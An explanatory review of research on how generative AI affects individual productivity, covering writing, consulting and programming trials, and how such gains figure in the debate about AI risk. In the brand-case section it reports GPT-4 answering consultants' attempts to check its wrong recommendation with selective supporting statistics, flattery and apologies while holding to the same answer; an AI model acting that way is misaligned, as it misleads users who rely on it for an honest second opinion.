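# Everyday AI use and individual productivity: the evidence on gains and their weight in the debate about AI risk

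## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or other content in response to instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. People use them to draft emails, summarize documents, write programs and look things up, and more recently to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The tools spread quickly. *AI has an awful image problem*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Irish Times in April 2026, cites a Stanford University finding that generative AI reached 53 per cent of the population in the surveyed countries within three years.

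Over the same period, public debate about the technology's dangers has intensified. It covers lost jobs, deepfakes, the effect of data centers on power bills, and the possibility that far more capable systems could one day escape human control. Some commentators think the debate has become lopsided. They say that ordinary users save time and effort every day and that this gets little attention. Whether they are right depends on how much time people save, what that time is worth, and exactly what the commentators are claiming, since their complaint combines several claims.

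### Who makes the complaint

Alex Karnal and Brian Kreiter make the claim most directly in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI* (2026), an opinion essay for TIME, which warns that people absorbed in what might go wrong could "stop paying attention to what is beginning to go right". Both have a financial stake in AI through Braidwell, the investment firm they founded, which has made AI a centerpiece of its strategy, as Sen (2026) reported for Reuters. Its main fund held roughly $3.1 billion at the end of 2025, and the firm has backed Lila Sciences, which is trying to build AI that runs thousands of experiments in parallel, and Proxima, which uses AI to design medicines. These investments are in medical AI rather than office work, and although a drug that AI helped to discover and an hour saved on a slide deck are both benefits, evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

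Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, blames the industry's marketing. He spoke after the US elections of November 2026, which exposed hostility to data centers. *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report whose headline put the voters' verdict at 43-1 against data centers, described companies rushing to offer the public a new deal. Eric Hal Schwartz's TechRadar feature, *Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits*, takes its title from Schmidt's remarks to Axios. Schmidt added that companies talk about the negatives and leave out the positives, and that people focus on the negatives.

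Schmidt is a billionaire whose fortune comes largely from Google, one of the leading AI developers. His account of AI's benefits also shows why they are awkward to market. A few weeks earlier, Fore (2026) had reported in the Fortune article *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* that Schmidt used to spend twelve-hour days in meetings to coordinate his teams. He expects AI to remove that burden, along with thousands of jobs for the "glue people" who do the coordinating. A manager may well count this as a productivity gain, but the glue people probably will not.

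Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had made much the same complaint in August. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026), he told a podcast that AI builders had spent years discussing extinction and job losses but had not done a good job of explaining the benefits or how to reduce the downsides. He would rather present AI as a source of personal freedom, and he predicted an unprecedented boom in small businesses. Many took the remarks as a dig at competitors such as Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned about job losses.

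In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) uses history to reach a similar conclusion. Schlott grants that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and even think, but argues that past technologies made lives better and that the past is a helpful guide. Cato is a libertarian think tank in Washington that favors free markets and light regulation, so the prior commitment here is political.

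The complaint may be true despite these interests, and investors and executives often know the products well. But their word is a poor substitute for measurement, and so is the word of people who benefit from alarm about AI.

### The reply that people understand AI and dislike it

Schwartz disagrees with Schmidt's diagnosis. In the TechRadar feature, he writes that millions of people have used ChatGPT and Gemini, for good and ill, and can appreciate the benefits while remaining unhappy about AI. Ford (2026) was harsher in *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics*, published in the left-leaning magazine The New Republic. He argued that the industry had cheerfully advertised its products as bad for ordinary people, who then decided that this should have consequences. According to Free Press Journal, some of Altman's critics similarly argued that the problem is less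 poor communication than that the public is rejecting the bargain of risk and trust AI companies propose.

Somebody might understand the benefits and still object for economic reasons. The column in The Irish Times points out that the gains from economic upheavals tend to spread across the population while the pains fall on particular places and people. It argues that resistance was rational for the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, because ordinary workers waited decades to benefit from the productivity gains of the industrial revolution.

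The reply has a gap, though, because someone can know that ChatGPT helped with last week's presentation without knowing how much AI helps people in general. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a September 2026 column, says that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine. It gives the example of a mid-career manager who has little time to experiment, worries about being replaced, uses AI for searches and better emails, and does not understand the hype. This manager may have judged the tools correctly or may be missing most of what they can do, and the example, which Axios offers without survey figures, cannot show which is true.

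### Three claims in one

Pulled apart, the complaint contains three claims:

1. The gains that ordinary users get from AI are large.
2. Public debate gives those gains less weight than they deserve.
3. The reason is that warnings about AI rest on anecdotes about worst cases.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Even if AI saved the average office worker three hours a week and everybody knew it, the debate might still focus on danger, and would be right to if the danger were serious enough. Small gains could get too little attention if most people believed there were none. And warnings could rest on weak anecdotes while the gains happened to get about as much attention as they deserve.

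The advocates do not agree on the cause either. Axios describes AI labs as unsure how to show benefits while social media and the mainstream press are full of "horror stories" about rogue or ruinous AI, which fits the idea that vivid cases drive the fear. Schmidt and Altman instead point to the industry's own leaders. If they are right, much of the gloom comes from people who build the technology and reason about where it is heading, and rebutting every horror story would not answer their warnings.

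### What "under-weighted" could mean

Something is under-weighted if it gets less weight than it should. The advocates seldom name the standard for how much weight it should get, and at least three are available.

One measure is the share of attention that benefits and harms each receive. A researcher can count how many news stories or speeches in a sample deal with each, but no particular share is obviously correct. For example, newspapers report plane crashes and not safe landings, and few readers think this is unfair to aviation.

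Another standard is the accuracy of public beliefs. The researcher asks people what AI does for its users and compares their answers with what studies have measured. This test has a right answer, at least in principle. People who guess too low give the gains too little weight, while users who overestimate their own savings give them too much, so the results could count against either the advocates or their opponents.

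The most demanding standard is weight in a cost-benefit comparison, which puts gains and harms on a common scale and accounts for how likely each is. A person can be right about how much time AI saves and still give those savings less weight than a tail risk, an outcome that is unlikely but extremely bad. People who disagree on this standard often disagree about probabilities, or about how to count a loss to people who received none of the benefit, and more facts about time savings will not resolve those disagreements.

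Karnal, Kreiter, Schmidt and Schwartz could all be right, since much of their disagreement looks different when these standards are kept separate. Karnal and Kreiter are worried about attention. Schmidt is worried about belief, since marketing aims to change what people think a product will do for them. Schwartz in effect answers that beliefs are accurate enough and that the public has done its own weighing.

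### Speed and value

Testing the claim that the gains are large requires its own definitions. Individual productivity is what one person produces per hour of work, allowing for quality. Many studies of AI measure something narrower, the speed gain, which is the change in how long a given task takes when a person uses AI. The value gain is the change in the worth of everything the person produces.

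An analyst might spend four hours of a forty-hour week on a report for her department and, with AI, finish it in two. Her speed gain on the report is large, but the report is no better, the same colleagues read it, and they make the same decisions. If she spends the spare two hours making charts nobody wants, her value gain is zero. If she goes home two hours early, it is still zero, although her output per hour over the week has risen by about 5 per cent and the free time is worth something to her.

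Speeding up a task saves little time overall if the task takes up only a small share of the working week. If a task takes up a share *s* of someone's working time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the same week's work takes 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of the time it did before. For the analyst, *s* is 0.1 and *k* is 2, so the result is 0.95. If AI let her finish the report ten times as fast, the figure would fall only to 0.91, and she could do about 10 per cent more work, provided that she had more work worth doing.

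METR, a research organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, studied transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. In a February note, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code had cut the time seven technical employees spent on the tasks they used it for by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 13. The author treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true effect on productivity is substantially lower. The author adds that people who finish such tasks ten times faster probably do not create ten times as much value.

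Part of the explanation is that AI changes which tasks people take on. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they were creating with AI, as distinct from how long their tasks would have taken without it. To illustrate the difference, METR describes a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, so the speed gain looks enormous. But if the researcher would never have built it by hand, AI has not saved those hours, and the only gain is the dashboard itself, which may not be worth much.

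Timing existing tasks can also understate AI's gains, because it misses the new products and businesses that AI makes possible. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, described these as "numerator" effects to the Financial Times columnist whose piece ran in The Irish Times. He distinguished them from "denominator" effects, which lower the cost of producing things.

### How studies measure the gains, and how they go wrong

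The easiest method is to collect self-reports, which are people's own estimates of what AI does for them. Surveys can gather thousands of these at little cost, but they are unreliable. The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* recalls an earlier METR experiment in which AI made workers about 20 per cent slower, although they thought it had helped, and concludes that self-reported gains are generally significant overestimates. Asking about value instead of speed is better but does not solve this problem, because METR's 349 respondents still answered from impression.

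Comparisons between workers who use AI and workers who do not are open to selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those outside it. Keen users may be more skilled than their colleagues, or have jobs that suit the tools, and might have produced more even without AI. A company also creates a selection effect when it publishes only its most successful AI projects.

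In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance which people or tasks get AI. With enough people or tasks, the two groups will be alike on average in every other respect, so the researchers can attribute any difference in results to the AI. This is the strongest design for testing whether AI causes a gain.

A trial's result still depends on who agrees to take part. In a February 2026 update on a newer experiment, METR (2026) reported that more and more software developers were declining to join because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helps these developers most, the trial misses the largest gains and understates the speedup, which METR thinks probably happened. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It judged the data an unreliable signal of how AI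 tools were affecting productivity.

### Why every result needs a date

METR added that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had before. Any figure for the effect of "AI" applies to particular models, used at a particular time by people with a particular amount of practice. A model can easily be out of date by the time researchers have run, analyzed and published a trial of it. A slowdown with one generation of coding tools is weak evidence about the next. A large gain from an early chatbot also may not recur in the next study, which may involve harder tasks or more experienced workers. A result is hard to use without the name of the model or at least the dates of the experiment.

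The delay affects the two sides of the debate differently. Evidence on everyday benefits comes mostly from models that the public has had for months or years. Many of the starkest warnings come from staff at AI labs, who, as Axios notes, work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and with early training data on future models months ahead. An old trial with a modest result may therefore understate what users gain today, and it provides very little evidence about the systems that worry lab staff.

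## Randomized trials on writing and analysis tasks

Much of the careful evidence on how AI affects a single piece of office work comes from trials that last an afternoon or less. Researchers recruit people from one occupation, give them a task that resembles their work, and let a randomly chosen part of the group use an AI system. They record how long everyone takes. Other professionals then grade the results without knowing who used AI, because knowing could bias the grades.

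Researchers usually pay extra for good work, because participants paid a flat fee have an incentive to rush. Many also give everyone a task to do without AI beforehand, so they can measure each person's initial skill and see whether weaker or stronger participants gained more.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* is a 2023 study by two MIT economists, Noy and Zhang. In January and February of that year, they recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They included managers, marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts and human resources staff. Each participant did two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes from their own line of work, such as writing a press release, a short report or a delicate email.

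Between the two tasks, half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-3.5 model, and learned that they could use it. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a text editor of little use for the task, so that both groups had to sign up for a new tool. Everyone earned $10 plus up to $14 for quality. Three experienced people from the same occupation graded each piece from 1 to 7. The graders agreed only moderately (the correlation between any two was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement), which makes a single grade unreliable but matters much less for an average over hundreds of people.

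On the second task, the comparison group took 27 minutes on average. The group given access to ChatGPT took about 40 per cent less time, and its average grade was 18 per cent higher, at roughly 4.5 instead of 3.8. These figures probably understate ChatGPT's effect on the people who used it, because a fifth of those with access chose not to use it and between 10 and 20 per cent of the comparison group used it anyway.

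Weaker writers gained the most. Participants with low grades on the first task improved by one to two points with ChatGPT and finished about 10 minutes sooner. Participants with high grades saved as much time, but their grades did not change. The correlation between participants' grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. More recent experiments, such as *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), test whether AI also narrows the productivity gap between people with more and less schooling.

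The gap closed largely because people handed in what ChatGPT wrote. A third of the group with access said they submitted its first output unedited. Those who reported editing spent only about three minutes on the task after pasting in the text, and those who edited longer did not get higher grades. When Noy and Zhang gave graders raw ChatGPT output, it scored as well as the work of people who had used the tool. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls handing in AI output like this "passive pasting" and suggests that it may explain much of the leveling that trials find on simple writing tasks. The review also finds that AI reliably speeds up writing but does not always improve it.

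So the 40 per cent figure mostly measures how much sooner a person can obtain an acceptable document, rather than how much faster they write. The difference may not matter for a press release, but it matters more when the writer has to understand the document afterwards.

Noy and Zhang also checked whether people used ChatGPT at work after the experiment. Two weeks later, 34 per cent of the group that had been given ChatGPT said they had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18 per cent of the others. After two months the figures were 42 and 27 per cent. Because access in the experiment was random, the gap is good evidence that many people found ChatGPT worth using once they had tried it. They rated it somewhat less useful in their jobs than in the experiment. About a third of those who were not using it said it was not useful to them, mostly because it lacked information about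 their company or its customers.

### Consultants and a new shoe

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and his co-authors tested a stronger model, GPT-4, with participants who had more at stake. In May and June 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) each set aside five hours for the experiment. The firm counted full participation toward annual bonuses and reported the best performers to the committee that oversees consultants' careers. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (D3) summarized the main results in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), written for the study's formal publication that March.

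The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write good instructions for it. About half of the consultants then spent 90 minutes developing a new product for a footwear company. Across 18 questions, they had to come up with at least ten ideas for a shoe, pick one, divide the market into segments, write slogans and a press release, and outline a magazine article about the process.

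Consultants who had GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the questions, worked roughly 25 per cent faster and produced answers that graders rated about 32 per cent higher. Nobody could leave early, so the speed figure measures how soon people reached the last question, and they had no incentive to hurry. Consultants in the bottom half on a preliminary task improved by 31 per cent, and those in the top half by 11 per cent.

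Dell'Acqua and his co-authors compared each consultant's answer with the text GPT-4 had given that person and found that most of these consultants had also pasted in nearly all of it. Those who kept more got better grades. Consultants with GPT-4 also proposed shoes that were more alike than those proposed by consultants without it. A firm that asks several people for ideas because it wants variety would therefore gain less than the individual grades suggest.

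### The brand case

The other 373 consultants got a task that looked no harder, but the researchers had designed it so that the model would fail at it. In the task, the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company, wanted to know which of its three brands (for men, women and children) to invest in to increase revenue. Participants received a spreadsheet with each brand's financial results and a set of interviews with company insiders. They had to write the chief executive a note of 500 to 750 words that named one brand, explained the choice and suggested what to do with the brand.

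Finding the right brand requires combining the spreadsheet with the interviews, which contain details that change how the numbers should be read. Someone who reads only the spreadsheet will reach a plausible but wrong answer. GPT-4 read the figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews. It then produced a confident, well-organized argument for the wrong brand, and many consultants adopted it.

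| Group | Correct answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60% | 26 minutes |

The share of wrong answers was about 15 per cent without AI, 29 per cent in the AI group without the overview and 40 per cent in the AI group with it. The overview did not reduce errors and may have increased them, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Both AI groups worked faster, so if the trial had measured only speed, AI would have appeared to help on this task too.

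Graders also rated how coherent each recommendation was, separately from whether it named the right brand. Recommendations that consultants wrote with GPT-4 scored more than a point higher on a ten-point scale than those written without it. AI use seemed to raise scores even among people who chose the wrong brand, though that estimate is less certain because it is based on only 105 people. A manager who judges the thinking by the quality of the writing would be worse off with the AI-assisted recommendations.

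Checking the answer with the chatbot itself did not help much either, and a consultant could easily mistake its replies for a second opinion. An MIT Sloan article by Walsh, *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a follow-up analysis of 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's advice on the brand case. When they asked for justification, its replies added statistics that supported the original recommendation. When they pressed further, the replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of greater care, but still recommended the same brand.

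Downes doubts that the exercise has a correct answer, and says that a business student and a professor might defend different choices equally well. That is a reasonable worry about any business case, but nearly 85 per cent of the consultants who worked alone picked the same brand out of three, which suggests that the documents support that choice. His other objection, that the researchers studied a model from 2023, is harder to answer. The case shows that skilled people can follow a fluent wrong answer, but not how often current models give one.

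### Do better models bring bigger gains?

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work alone or with one of 13 AI models of different sizes and ages. They did tasks from their professions, such as revising a report on a company's expansion or evaluating supplier contracts. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15 each, or $30 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

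Averaged over all 13 models, participants with AI earned 81 per cent more base pay per minute. Base pay per task was fixed, so this means they took roughly 45 per cent less time per task. Their grades rose by 18 per cent. Both results are close to Noy and Zhang's from early 2023, but the average includes old and small models, so it doesn't show how much the newest ones help.

To estimate what a newer model adds, Merali compared models by release date. Each additional year of progress was associated with an 8 per cent cut in task time, or about two minutes on a 25-minute task. Even this may overstate the gain. Merali assigned the group without AI to month zero on the same timeline, so part of the trend may reflect the difference between having a chatbot and having none.

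Merali also had the models do the analytical tasks alone, and the same kind of graders scored their output. The best models averaged more than 6 out of 7 for quality, while people without AI averaged 3.5. Yet people who worked with AI averaged about 4.3 no matter which model they had. They improved the drafts of weak models, but with strong models they submitted worse work than the model produced alone.

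Merali concludes that the users lowered the quality of the output toward their own level. They may have edited good drafts badly, given the models vaguer instructions than the researcher did, or left out part of the material. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. The lower quality cost the users money, since work graded 5 or higher earned double.

This ceiling does not seem universal. A year earlier, Merali (2024) ran a similar trial with 300 professional translators. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made translators 12.3 per cent faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations, a modest improvement. (A standard deviation measures how widely grades spread around their average.) A better draft may be easier to benefit from in translation than in consulting, or the two groups may have worked differently.

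The consultants, analysts and managers gained much less from AI on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 per minute on writing and analysis but by only $0.34 on these tasks, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Merali's participants used text chatbots with little or no access to tools. AI agents that can operate a spreadsheet remove much of that obstacle, so this result is probably the most outdated part of the study.

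### Whether the failures persist

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which AI improved the drafts of practicing patent lawyers. The effects on the lawyers' skill, measured when they later worked without AI, were more mixed.

People's tendency to trust wrong AI answers has persisted beyond GPT-4. In experiments that Shaw and Nave published in 2026, people adopted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and reported more confidence even after the AI had made mistakes. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", according to Yao's summary of their work. It closely resembles what went wrong in the brand case three years earlier, though the setting was different.

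Models can also give poor business advice. Fortune (2026) reported on a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, in which several models answered questions about workplace problems. They tended to recommend the option closest to current management buzzwords, even when another suited the situation better. No human users took part, so the study does not show how many managers would have followed the advice.

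Gains also depend on how people use AI. In Chen and Chan's 2024 advertising study, which Yao cites, experts wrote worse ads when a model drafted the text for them, while non-experts wrote better ads when it gave feedback on their own drafts. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, similarly found in its review of experiments that gains depend on whether the tool suits the task and whether the user has the expertise to judge the output.

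On balance, people work faster with newer models, and the models produce much better work on their own, but it is less clear that people using AI now hand in much better work than they did in 2023. A current model may well not repeat GPT-4's mistake about Kleding, but there is little reason to expect users to stop accepting such mistakes when the next model is released. Better models could reduce the harm this does by making fewer mistakes, or increase it by getting users out of the habit of looking for them.

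### What half an hour cannot show

All of these results depend on tasks that researchers chose, and the choice can favor AI. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, which is what ChatGPT does best. The tasks did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. They considered testing for accuracy but decided that it would make the tasks artificial or the fact-checking too expensive. The 40 per cent time saving therefore does not account for the time a careful professional would spend verifying a report.

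The tasks were also fully specified, so participants could describe them to a chatbot in a paragraph. In most jobs, people have to work out what a report should say and whether anyone needs it. They do this with colleagues who know things that are not written down and who will object to the first draft. Merali's tasks took about an hour at most, so they also leave out the multi-day projects common in companies.

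A bad answer in a trial also has few consequences. A consultant who chose the wrong brand for Kleding got a lower mark, whereas a real client might have spent millions on that brand. The rewards for speed differ too. Participants on Prolific who finish early can move on to other paid work, but an employee who finishes early may get more to do, or may prefer to appear busy. Noy and Zhang add that people who hope for promotion may want to show visible effort or a personal style, and that ChatGPT is less useful for either. They expected the direct effect on productivity in real jobs to be somewhat smaller than in their experiment.

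The time saved on one task is also a smaller share of the whole working week, as it was for the analyst and her report. If tasks like these take up a quarter of someone's working time, doing them in 40 per cent less time saves 10 per cent of the week.

Merali's own forecast shows how much can hang on these short tasks. It starts from the 81 per cent gain in speed and assumes that task times keep falling by 8 per cent a year for five years, which brings the gain to 175 per cent. Merali then multiplies this by the share of tasks in the economy that AI could affect (19.9 per cent) and by labor's share of costs (57 per cent):

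0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

The result is a 20 per cent rise in US productivity over a decade. Without the assumed yearly improvement, the same formula gives about 9 per cent. With the 27 per cent gain that an earlier forecast took from trials of writing and call-center work, it gives about 3 per cent.

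## Randomized trials with programmers

Programming suits this kind of research better than most office work because automatic tests can check whether code works, and the systems that store code record who finished what and when. Researchers have run randomized trials of AI coding tools since 2022, with results ranging from programmers taking less than half as long with the tools to taking about a fifth longer. The tools improved over those years, but some of the variation comes from the tasks researchers assigned and what they measured.

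### One task against the clock

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial, run in May and June 2022, of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers hired 95 freelancers through the website Upwork, mostly from India and Pakistan, and randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy version of an HTTP server, the software that sends web pages to a browser. The researchers supplied a skeleton of the code and 12 automatic tests, and timed each participant until their program passed all the tests. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

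Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so Copilot cut the time by 55.8 per cent. With so few people, the estimate is rough, and its 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 21 to 89 per cent. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

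Early claims about AI and programming relied heavily on this figure. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, every later study that extended the work to a broader population has found a lower one. *How much does AI impact development speed* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the lower results, from a trial inside a company in which developers with AI were about 21 per cent faster.

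### Ordinary work at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers doing their normal jobs. Unlike a freelancer writing a toy server, they had colleagues to consult and existing programs they could break. Between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each chose at random which developers would get Copilot first. The analysis covers 4,867 people.

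These developers worked on different tasks, so the researchers counted pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for colleagues to review before they join the main program. The count is noisy. Developers at Microsoft averaged less than one a week before the experiment, and in many weeks they submitted none.

Many developers also ignored the offer. Two weeks into the Microsoft experiment, only 8.5 per cent of those invited had signed up, and the share reached 42.5 per cent only after two reminder emails the following February. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore mixes users with people who never tried the tool. In the first 29 weeks, developers whom Microsoft had offered Copilot completed about 4 per cent more pull requests than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average over that period, a little under a fifth of those offered Copilot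 had taken it up. If the offer affected only them, the effect on each user was about five times as large, or 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues refined this method by giving more weight to the weeks in which the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

Across the three companies, Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by an estimated 26 per cent among developers who adopted it, with a confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 per cent. The separate estimates were 27 per cent at Microsoft, 18 per cent at Accenture and 54 per cent at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs affected 42 per cent of the participants. Including the incomplete data from that experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21 per cent.

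Measured in tasks completed, the 26 per cent increase that Cui and colleagues found is about a fifth of the earlier result, not roughly half, as *Vibe Coding* describes it. Somebody who needs 55.8 per cent less time per task can do about 126 per cent more tasks in the same hours. Cui and colleagues give two plausible reasons for the difference. Copilot helps less with some real tasks than with a toy server, and developers spend only part of their day writing code.

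Newer employees at Microsoft gained more than longer-serving ones (39 against 13 per cent more pull requests), but the difference was not statistically significant. Demirer told MIT Sloan that for more experienced employees "we actually don't see much of an effect."

Microsoft ended its experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted Copilot too. The same problem did much more damage to a trial two years later.

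### Experienced developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial designed to avoid the weaknesses of both approaches. Becker and colleagues argued that a basic server is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code that AI models learned from. Counting pull requests in real jobs avoids this problem, but a developer can split the same work into more requests, although Cui and colleagues think that what counts as one request stays fairly stable within a company. Becker and colleagues chose to time real tasks that the developers had defined in advance.

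METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, programs whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid generative AI. Developers could use any AI tools they chose, or none, on 136 tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. METR paid them $150 an hour.

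The work took place between February and June 2025. When developers used AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Each developer could use AI on some tasks but not on others, so the result does not depend on whether the faster programmers ended up in the same group.

By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder. The developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the equation

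log *T* = *α* + *β*·*AI* + *δ*·log *F*

where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change due to AI is then *e*^*β* − 1. Without the correction, tasks with AI took 34 per cent longer. With it, they took 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

So AI had slowed these developers down. The lower end of the interval is close to zero, and another 16 developers might have produced a noticeably different figure. But the slowdown also appeared when the researchers took times from screen recordings instead of the developers' own records.

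### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 per cent, although they had actually been slower with it. The outside experts surveyed were further off, with 34 economists predicting savings of 39 per cent and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38 per cent.

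The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

Participants with Copilot in the 2022 trial made the opposite mistake, guessing on average that it had made them 35 per cent more productive, well short of the measured gain. The comparison group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average guess. People in both trials therefore guessed that the benefit was moderate, although AI more than halved the time taken in one trial and increased it in the other. Perhaps people asked about their own speed mostly report a general belief that AI helps a fair amount.

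Developers may also confuse speed with ease. One developer in METR's trial said that work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69 per cent of the developers kept using Cursor. Less tiring work benefits the person doing it, but in a survey about hours saved it will appear as saved time.

### Why AI may have slowed them down

Developers never had to use AI, so any who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including overconfidence in the tools.

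Two other explanations for the slowdown concern the developers' knowledge. Someone who has spent five years on a project can often make a change faster than they can explain it to an AI system, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks that developers knew best. Much of what they knew was also unwritten, so the AI system didn't have it. One developer gave the example of a line that had to stay so the program would still work with older versions.

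The projects' size made the AI less effective, and it sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code. Its output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but about 9 per cent of their time went to reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4 per cent to waiting for it.

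The data only weakly support the explanation that participants slowed down because they did not know how to use the tools. Only 44 per cent had used Cursor before, and Domenic Denicola, a participant who worked on Google's Chrome browser, wrote that he had little experience with coding agents because company policy barred him from using most of the best ones at work. But developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and developers did not clearly improve over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI, which may mean that the skill takes a long time to learn, or may be particular to that developer.

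The programmers may also have done more on each task because AI made extras easier to add. With AI, they wrote 47 per cent more code relative to the forecast length of the task, but this could be due to chance, and those who said their tasks had grown slowed down less than the others. The researchers call their whole analysis of causes speculative because 246 tasks are too few to separate so many.

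The researchers did not claim that AI slowed down most programmers, and they thought it might well help on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also expected that better models could speed up even the developers in the trial. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) likewise stresses how much the effect can vary with the developer, the task and the setting.

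### Programmers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to see how the effect was changing. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. In the table, a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

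| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and the ten developers who returned are not the same group as the original 16, so the first two rows do not establish a swing from a slowdown to a speedup. The new developers' result is hard to reconcile with the explanations for the slowdown in the first trial. Many of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where AI should have helped more, yet they appeared to gain less than the returning developers. The intervals overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance.

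METR calls the data very weak evidence of how much the speedup grew, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. As agents such as Claude Code became common during 2025, more developers refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial probably lost some of the people AI would have sped up most.

Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

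A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI would cut her total from 20 hours to 15, saving 25 per cent. If she keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, a saving of only about 8 per cent. Random assignment cannot correct this, because she removes the tasks before the researchers assign any.

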